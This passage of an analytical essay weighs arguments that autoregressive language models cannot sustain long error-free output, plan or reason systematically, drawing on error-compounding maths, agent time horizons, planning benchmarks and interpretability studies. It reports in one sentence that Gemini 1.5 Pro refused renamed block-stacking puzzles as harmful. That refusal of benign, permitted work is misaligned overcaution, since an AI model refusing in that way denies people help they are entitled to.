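The arithmetic is correct, and the argument starts from a real feature of the mechanism. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates that each token the model produces stays in the input for every later prediction, and that the model itself cannot roll back an early error. In the four-premise schema, the missing feature is a way to undo mistakes, which is supposedly required for producing long, correct output.

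### Four assumptions

The formula depends on four assumptions:

- Errors are independent, so an error at one token makes an error at another neither more nor less likely.
- The error rate is the same at every position.
- Nothing that the model writes later can undo a wrong token.
- Every token matters, so a single wrong one spoils the answer.

*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The assumption makes a large difference. Suppose a model answers nine questions in ten without mistakes and gets 10% of the tokens wrong on the tenth. Its average error rate is 1% per token, as in LeCun's example, but about 90% of its answers are flawless whether they have 100 tokens or 1,000.

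The fourth assumption is also doubtful. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, while grammar and the accumulating context almost settle the rest. If an answer has k key tokens with error rate a, and the others have a much lower error rate b, the formula becomes

P(right) = (1 − a)ᵏ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

With 20 key tokens among 1,000, a at 0.01 and b at zero, the answer is right 82% of the time. But this model also assumes that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, which seems doubtful for a long proof or computer program, and that b keeps falling towards zero. Even if b levels off at 0.0001, a text of 100,000 tokens almost always contains an error.

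The argument also depends on what counts as an error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* measures how much less likely the chosen token was than the model's top choice, and adds up these gaps over the text. By that measure, a model that writes "large" where "big" was slightly more likely is already drifting. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defends the accumulation argument more carefully, allowing a measure of drift that ignores synonyms and paraphrases. He derives a lower bound of 1 − exp(−εL) on the probability that an answer of L tokens ends up wrong. The bound holds only if the chance of departing from the target is at least ε at every step (the paper has "at most", which seems to be a slip) and a departure lasts until the end of the answer, so the formal version still needs the third assumption, that the model cannot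 get back on course.

### Getting back on course

A model can correct an earlier token by writing more tokens, although it cannot delete it. Sawtell-Rickson gave a small version of Llama 3, a model from Meta, the opening words "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued, "Wait, no that's not true", and named Facebook. In some runs, though, it continued as if the statement were true. Reasoning models do this kind of correction at length, trying an approach, finding a problem and starting again. Users usually care only about the final answer.

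A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose an answer that is on track goes off with probability 0.01 at each step, and an answer that is off track returns with probability 0.2. If x is the probability of being on track now, the probability at the next step is

0.99x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.79x

The chance x that the answer is on track settles where x = 0.2 + 0.79x, which gives x = 0.2/0.21, or about 95%. The distance from that value is multiplied by 0.79 at each step, so if the answer starts on track, the chance gets close to 95% within about 20 steps and stays there however long the answer is.

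| Steps | Never off track | On track at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95.2% |

The middle column shows the results of LeCun's formula, which recovery from errors does not change. It applies to tasks where a single error means failure, such as a series of irreversible bank transfers. The last column is more relevant to a mathematics problem where only the final answer counts.

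These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on the chance of recovery. If that chance is 0.001 instead of 0.2, the long-run share of time on track is only 9%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes checking whether a two-state model like this one fits real success rates better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

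An old reason to doubt that language models recover well from mistakes is that they have had little practice continuing their own text. In pretraining, a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues what it has written itself, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that it did make errors accumulate with length in the language models of the time. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the problem because it reflects only the average error per step.

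Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran a cleaner test on newer models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps.

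Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without a chain of thought, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken about 69 turns to reach that point. This result supports the skeptic's argument, since the task was trivial and the models failed sooner than the formula would suggest from their accuracy on the first step.

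To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, apparently because the context had grown long, though this drop was very small in very large models. The larger the share of wrong totals the researchers put into the record, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, also appeared in larger models. A likely explanation is that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with more mistakes.

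Self-conditioning makes errors dependent in a way that supports LeCun's argument. It lowers the chance of recovering from a mistake, though it doesn't affect the probability of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first mistake. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed runs on three more realistic tests of AI agents, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They admit that this classification is subjective.

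Unlike models that answered without thinking, the reasoning models in the Qwen3 family were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of mistakes. It may also have helped that the software removed old chains of thought from the record, so the model worked out each turn afresh. Telling models to check their earlier totals did not remove the effect of earlier errors, and some models made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

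The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn while staying at least 80% accurate. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro added 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All of these models produce one token at a time, and the ones that wrote far more tokens did far better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra token is mainly another chance for error.

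Sinha and colleagues also turned LeCun's formula around. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and permanent, the number of steps a model can complete with overall success rate s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, H is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999. Raising p by less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. So even if all of LeCun's assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on length unless something stops p from rising, and the argument gives no reason why p would stop.

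### Checkers, votes and a million steps

The software around a model can make recovery much more reliable by using a checker. If the checker rejects a step, the software can discard it and ask the model for another, so the wrong tokens don't have to stay in the context. Miranda's example of a checker is Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong, and a checker catches 99% of those errors without rejecting any good steps. Then about 0.01% of accepted steps are wrong, and the probability of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 0.004% to about 90%.

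Many tasks have no such checker, but the software can ask the model several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach about as far as it would go. Their system repeats each step until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single attempt is right with probability p, and all the wrong attempts agree with each other (the worst case), the correct answer wins with probability

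1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a million steps, so a million-step task succeeds about a third of the time. Raising k to 4 increases the success rate to about 99%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so voting can offset the exponential decay with a reasonable amount of computation.

The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every one correctly. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. Each call produced one move and the resulting position, and the next call received only that move, that position and the general strategy. The system used k = 3 and discarded any response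 that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such responses were wrong more often.

Voting works only if repeated attempts at a step do not tend to make the same mistake. In a trial of 10,000 steps, run twice, the model never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, some steps were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Without the rule for discarding suspicious responses, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would produce. Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' addition task, probably because all the attempts at a turn shared one record of earlier turns, including its mistakes.

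So an autoregressive model can be the working part of a system that makes a million correct decisions in a row. A skeptic can reply that Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the task into tiny steps in advance, and that a short ordinary program solves the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues accept these limits and consider it an open problem to find such a division automatically. They also agree with LeCun that a single model working through the whole task would fail, at least with the models of the time.

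### How long a task can agents finish?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, provides evidence from more realistic work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert takes on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the logarithm of the human time.

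GPT-4 came out in the same month as LeCun's slide, and METR (2026) puts the model's horizon at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because the latest models fail at relatively few of them. The tasks are mostly software problems that a program can score, so the horizons may not carry over to other work. A model with a 16-hour horizon also still fails half the time on tasks of that length.

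Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that the early METR data fit a formula very like LeCun's, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task (a constant hazard rate), its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, and its 50% horizon is a half-life. Doubling the length squares the probability of success. The horizon for another success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the half-life, which is about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter.

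On this reading, an agent with a half-life of 16 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks where any one failure ruins the whole task, and that agents at the time were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would imply, perhaps because people recover better. But Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

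In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A newer analysis had fitted a curve with an extra parameter for how the hazard changes over a task, where 1 means it stays constant and lower values mean it falls. The estimates were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. A falling hazard would suggest that an agent becomes less likely to fail in the next minute the longer it has worked without failing, whereas accumulating errors should make failure more likely.

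That conclusion may also be premature. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot show that the hazard falls within a task. An agent could have a constant hazard within each task, but a higher one on some tasks than on others. Most of its successes at long tasks would then be on the easier kind, so the combined curve would flatten as if the hazard fell during each task. Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations, because differences between tasks make the agent succeed or fail at the *same* tasks each time. Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five leading models in the older of two data sets, the hazard seemed to rise. These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot verify, including that repeated runs of a task are independent. A rise could also mean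 that longer tasks are harder for agents than the human times suggest.

It is therefore unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on, but the horizons have grown either way. Under Ord's original model, an increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours means that the chance of failure per minute of human work fell by a factor of more than 270, in language models that still produce one token at a time.

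### What remains of the argument

The argument fails as an impossibility claim. Its third assumption is false for models that correct themselves and for systems that check or vote, and its conclusion also requires a lower limit on e that nobody has derived from the mechanism. Long tasks may still be unsafe to hand over to a model.

A version of LeCun's formula still applies to errors that nobody catches or can reverse. In the recovery example, suppose that one departure in a hundred is permanent. Half of all runs still make some error within 69 steps, but the share that are recoverable halves only about every 7,000 steps. That decay is still exponential, and permanent errors matter most for agents that delete files or send messages. People using an agent should expect its 99% horizon to be far shorter than its 50% horizon, and should put checks before steps that nobody can undo.

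The formula also gives little reason to prefer a different kind of machine. Sawtell-Rickson points out that the world models LeCun favours also make imperfect predictions, and their errors can build up in the same way when they predict many steps ahead.

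## The argument that language models cannot plan

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard formal version, in which a state is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action can occur, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold just before that action and the goal holds at the end, so a simple program can check it.

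Their main test is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves one block at a time and can only pick up a block that has nothing on top of it. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. It is tempting to clear A and put it straight onto B, which achieves half the goal, but then B cannot move until A comes off again. The shortest plan has six actions:

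1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C down.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

Picking up B rather than A at the third step only makes sense to someone who has thought about what comes later.

### Constant time and approximate retrieval

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues have tested language models on such puzzles since 2022. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a model takes constant time to produce each token, however hard the question is. They imagine asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of logical axioms. No procedure can settle every question of this kind, and a program that tries may run forever, yet the model answers yes or no as quickly as it answers anything else. They conclude that it cannot be doing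 principled reasoning.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, argues that language models do "universal approximate retrieval" instead of planning. Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, mixing material from many sources. He grants that models know a great deal about which actions exist and what they do, but the hard part of planning is arranging the actions so that none of them spoils the conditions for another. He thinks people miss the models' failure to do this because they ask for things like wedding plans, which nobody checks step by step.

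In the four-premise schema, the argument runs as follows.

1. A language model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token and produces text that resembles its training data.
2. It does not search through possible sequences of actions.
3. Planning requires such a search.
4. Better prompts, fine-tuning and self-criticism will not supply it.

Kambhampati argues that fine-tuning a model on solved planning problems only turns planning into another kind of retrieval. His group also tested self-criticism by having GPT-4 colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points shared a colour. GPT-4 was no better at checking colourings than at producing them, and letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score because it rejected correct colourings it had already found. The group recommends LLM-Modulo, in which the model proposes plans and a separate, reliable program checks them.

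A model can spend more computation on a harder problem by writing a longer chain of thought, which weakens the point about constant time. Kambhampati and colleagues mention this in a footnote and reply that chain-of-thought prompts or step-by-step training amount to "changing the nature of the original prompt/training". That limits their argument to models that answer straight away. The theorem example also proves little about planning in particular, since ordinary computers cannot answer all such questions either. Blocksworld needs no search if any valid plan will do, because one can put every block on the table and then build the towers from the bottom up.

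The retrieval claim is more useful because it can be tested. If a model finds plans by recalling text about stacking blocks, changing the names of the actions should ruin its performance. The change should make no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches for plans and treats all names as arbitrary labels. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) includes a renamed version in which "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", "put down" becomes "succumb" and "stack" becomes "overcome". The first two steps of the six-step plan above would become "feast C from A" and "succumb C". The rules are otherwise the same, though they now allow attacking an object only "if there is harmony".

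### Results on PlanBench

The group's benchmark, *PlanBench* (2022), includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and plans of up to 16 steps. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues reported that GPT-3 solved 1% of them and GPT-4 about 34%. Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought added a percentage point or two, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on 1,000 solved problems raised its score to about 20%. An earlier version of the study, also called *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), reports a preliminary score of 78% for people.

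As predicted, renaming lowered GPT-4's score, to 4% with misleading names such as "attack" and to 2% with random strings. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) found the same pattern in later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 63% of the ordinary problems, but no model without reasoning training reached 5% on the misleading version. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer those problems on the grounds that doing so would be harmful.

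A system that reasoned partly from the meanings of words would also do worse without ordinary names, which carry useful information, so a drop like this does not prove retrieval. But it would be odd for such a system to lose nearly all its accuracy. GPT-4 still scored only 10% when the group's prompt included a translation back into the ordinary names. Retrieval was a reasonable explanation for the results of models from 2023 and early 2024.

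Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati also tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, within a week of their release in September 2024. The larger one, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports a similar gap on package-delivery problems, where o1-preview scored 94% with ordinary names and 52% with disguised ones.

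The group also tested o1-preview on 110 larger Blocksworld problems, with up to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, and it solved 24%. Given 100 problems that have no solution, it correctly identified 27 as unsolvable but produced a full, and necessarily wrong, plan for 54. It cost $42 per hundred problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the original problems on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

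The next generation of models did somewhat better, but the results didn't settle the matter. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on five kinds of problem. The full version of o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode tied for first place at 63.4%. Both did well on the problems about blocks and elevators. All the models struggled with problems about a robot bartender that can hold only one object at a time and needs a clean, empty glass for each drink. Goebel and Zips suspected that some of the successes came from memory, since even models without reasoning training did well on the elevator problems.

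### A shortcut in the training

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan gave a different reason to doubt that next-token predictors can plan. They considered the argument about accumulating errors incomplete because it assumes that the model has learned to predict each token nearly correctly, and they asked whether training always achieves this. When it does, software that checks and backtracks can often correct the plan.

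They are concerned about teacher forcing, the usual way of training on text, in which the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct earlier tokens rather than its own output. In some tasks, those correct tokens reveal the rest of the answer.

Their example is a path-finding task on a graph in which several arms lead out from one central point. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives a small one with these arms:

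- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The input lists the nine links in random order, along with the start, 4, and the target, 7. The model must write the path 4, 8, 2, 7. A person would probably work backwards from 7, finding the link from 2 to 7, then the one from 8 to 2, then the one from 4 to 8.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to get most of the answer. To predict the token after "4, 8", it only needs to find the link that starts at 8, and for the token after that, the link that starts at 2. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat does not help with the first step, where the model must look ahead to choose correctly among 9, 8 and 5.

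By then, the model can learn nothing more from the later tokens. It has to learn the whole backward search from one signal, whether its first token was right, and a search with even one wrong operation does no better than a random guess. If the search takes l operations and the model could use any of c candidates for each, there are cˡ combinations to try, or 100,000 for ten candidates and five operations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions, that learning from the first token alone takes time that grows exponentially with the number of operations.

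They trained two transformers and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, on 200,000 of these graphs until the models made no mistakes on the training examples. On new graphs of the same shape, the models picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about a fifth of the time. To confirm the cause, the researchers supplied a random first step, and the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the target. The task became easy when the models were trained to write the path backwards. The researchers also hid the correct tokens during training, so that a model had to predict the whole path at once. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't fit even the training examples.

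Frydenlund reproduced the failure independently, and a later paper co-written by Nagarajan, *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), reports it again on graphs of several sizes. The cause is less certain. Frydenlund found that small transformers trained with ordinary teacher forcing learned the task every time, on graphs with two to five arms, if the links of each arm stayed together in order and the question came before the graph. When he shuffled the links, they failed again, so part of the difficulty is piecing the arms together from scattered links. But *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a tree-shaped version in which earlier tokens do not give away later ones, and models trained on next-token prediction do begin to learn to plan there, as one would expect if the cheat was the problem.

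Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument is the better of the two, because they identify the missing signal and experiments support their account. But they use "cannot" in the third of the five senses, impossible with this training, and their argument covers only one contrived task. They conjecture that models trained on novels similarly learn to resolve a plot from a backstory but not to plan the backstory in advance, though they admit this is hard to test.

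They also point out that their task doesn't let the model write anything before the first step of its answer. A model that first writes "7, 2, 8, 4" as a chain of thought turns the hard task into the easy backward one. Reinforcement learning also avoids the shortcut, since it rewards whole attempts the model wrote itself and never shows it a correct beginning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) also treats planning as path-finding and gives theoretical reasons why reinforcement learning should help where learning from solved examples falls short.

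### Three hundred and sixty new problems

The strongest evidence against the claim that language models cannot plan comes from three planning researchers. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, revised 2026) tests models on eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 newly generated tasks of each kind. The tasks are far harder than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained a formal description of the task, worked examples from two other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes. A validation program checked every plan. For comparison, three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

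The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

| System | Original names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
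| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, lost all its successes when the names changed, as the retrieval claim predicts. GPT-5 lost about a quarter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6%. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's had 1,729.

Scrambling the names does not fully disguise a problem. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains of thought and found that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone. It identified Sokoban, for instance, as a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. Memory may have helped in those cases. But the model never recognised the other four domains, and its score fell by the same amount in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 on the others. This is not conclusive, because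 a chain of thought may leave out things that influenced the answer, but recall of familiar problems seems unlikely to explain most of the result.

The 11-task lead over the classical planners means much less, because it is small for 360 tasks attempted once each and depends on the choice of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in making sandwiches for children with allergies (44 tasks, against 31 for the best planner). It was well behind in coordinating planetary rovers (16 against 34) and in running an elevator (36 against 45). The claim that models cannot plan is false even if the planners come out ahead.

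All the tasks were also satisficing, meaning that any valid plan counted, however long. Finding the *shortest* plan is harder, and classical planners are still clearly better at it. In Blocksworld, Gemini often took everything apart and rebuilt from the table, a simple strategy, so its successes there are weak evidence that it can search. Sokoban is a better test because the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, or 14 with scrambled names, while the best planner solved 22.

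Classical planners also need far fewer computing resources than language models. A classical planner runs on one processor core and typically takes seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run, and Gemini sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a single scrambled task. A planner is the better choice for anyone who already has a formal description of the problem.

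### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Those plans came from models that could write at length before answering. Whether models also look ahead silently while writing ordinary text is a separate question, which bears on the second premise's claim that they do not consider where their output is going. The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's steps from "Dallas" to "Austin" studied this using rhymed verse. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) presented their study to a wider public.

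Researchers gave a language model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the last word to look for a rhyme. Normally the line ended with "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit". The same kind of change at other positions in the text had no effect.

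This is good evidence because it includes an intervention. Information about a later word can be present inside a model without the model using it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for silent planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and it must also shape the words in between to suit it. They tested this on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Alibaba's smallest Qwen-3 model always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" where it was needed. When they switched off the larger model's features for the coming word, it wrote "an" less often.

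It is less clear how far ahead models plan. The Qwen models often chose a rhyme early, but Hanna and Ameisen found that even the large ones did not shape the rest of the line to lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of rhyme planning at the line break in Google's Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tried to predict upcoming tokens from a model's internal state while it wrote a chain of thought. The top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens, except in tasks where the text follows a regular pattern.

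At least one language model picks a word in advance and writes towards it, which refutes the idea that next-token predictors never look past the next token. Arranging a few hundred actions requires much more planning, and models that do it seem to depend heavily on what they write down.

### The skeptics' reply

Kambhampati's group can answer that the models that now succeed are of a different kind from those it wrote about. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati called o1 "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models, an approximate reasoner rather than an approximate retriever. The footnote about changing the training appeared months before o1, so the group did not invent the distinction afterwards. The results also fit this answer, since GPT-4.1 planned about as badly as the group would have expected, and Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's improvement probably came from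 its training for problems that require reasoning.

But those who make this reply can no longer rely on the argument about constant time. Reasoning models also spend no extra computation on a difficult token, so if that ruled out planning, Gemini 3.1 Pro could not plan either. Reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought could change whatever held the earlier models back.

The results therefore refute the fourth premise, that nothing developers could add to an autoregressive model would let it plan. A reasoning model may or may not be the same kind of system, but the 2024 paper's claim was about "auto-regressive LLMs" in general. The third premise, that planning requires search, remains open because nobody has shown how much Gemini searches in its chains of thought and how much it relies on strategies that happen to work.

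Like Bar-Hillel with his learning machines, Kambhampati and colleagues had noticed a possible exception to their argument. They wrote that there was no reason to expect useful self-criticism from models unless their training included corrections as well as correct answers. Their advice to check a model's plans with a separate program has held up better than their claim that language models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues still needed a separate program to tell which of its plans were valid.

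## The argument that they cannot reason systematically or deliberately

Skeptics also argue that neural networks cannot reason systematically, meaning that they cannot apply a rule to new combinations of familiar parts. This argument is decades older than today's models. A separate argument, now supported by theorems, is that a language model cannot reason deliberately, meaning that it cannot work through as many dependent steps as a problem needs, because every input goes through the same fixed number of layers.

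### John loves the girl

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case against neural networks as a theory of the mind. They observed that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorized English from an enormous phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, but real speakers never have such gaps. They called this property systematicity and argued that thought has it too. They were even willing to bet that animals have it, and that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square.

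They explain systematicity by saying that thoughts have parts. If a thought consists of symbols for John, loving and the girl, and the rules for combining symbols apply to any symbol of the right type, then anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A network with one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "John as the one loved" does not guarantee this, because nothing in its design relates the two units.

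*Systematicity redux* sets out the resulting dilemma. If a network cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing symbols and rules, it is only an account of the hardware, not an alternative to the symbolic theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

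The second half of the dilemma is no objection to building a machine that reasons. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, and an engineer who built such a network would have a systematic reasoner. Their argument is about what explains human thought and does not rule out a neural network that reasons, although people sometimes cite it as if it did.

In one passage, Fodor and Pylyshyn did make a claim about capability. They wrote that network architectures "cannot, by their very nature, support an expandable memory", because adding memory means adding units, which changes the machine. A conventional computer can take more memory and run the same program. So can a language model that writes a chain of thought, because the text serves as its memory and the weights stay the same as the text grows, up to the context limit.

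### Learning to jump twice

Thirty years later, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the argument into an experiment. *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017; published at a conference in 2018) introduced SCAN, a miniature language of 20,910 commands that each translate into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual kind for language before transformers, on some of the commands and tested them on others.

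With training commands chosen at random, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining commands right. This was an easy test, because the training set contained commands very similar to nearly every test command. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

In their most direct test of systematicity, they trained networks on "jump" only by itself, but on the other verbs both alone and in every combination, such as "walk twice" and "run opposite left". The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", and the best one got 1.2% right. Adding 32 different combinations with "jump" to the training set raised accuracy to 88.4%, so the networks could learn the pattern, but they needed many examples of something that a person would get from the rule.

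Even when the networks did well, they made odd mistakes. In the same test with "turn left" instead of "jump", the best network reached 90.3% accuracy, probably because turning left is also part of many other commands. Yet one network performed "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left". It is hard to imagine a person understanding the longer command but not the shorter one.

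These results depended partly on the particular networks tested. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) repeated the experiments and found that well-tuned models with attention generalized to some degree. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) still concluded that recurrent networks generalize by similarity and fail when a test requires systematic rules, as Fodor and the psychologist Gary Marcus had conjectured.

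Lake and Baroni thought networks lacked the ability to extract rules from training data, but they did not claim that networks could never acquire it. They suggested, among other things, training a network on many small learning problems governed by similar rules, so that it would learn how to pick up rules. They did this themselves six years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), by training a small transformer on a long series of invented languages. The same words had new meanings in each language, so the network could not rely on memorized meanings. It had to work out the meanings from a few examples and then interpret new combinations of the words.

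People gave the expected answer about four times in five on a test of this kind, and the trained network did about as well. It also solved the "jump" problem almost perfectly. It failed when the output had to be longer than any in its training, so it had learned to recombine words but not to extend the pattern without limit. Critics could also fairly say that it was systematic only in the type of task it had practised. But the network had no built-in symbols or rules, so the experiment refutes the claim that a standard network cannot learn to recombine known parts systematically.

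### What a single pass can compute

The argument about deliberate reasoning has a firmer basis. It comes from the theory of circuits and is related to Kambhampati's point that a model spends constant time on each token, but it is more rigorous.

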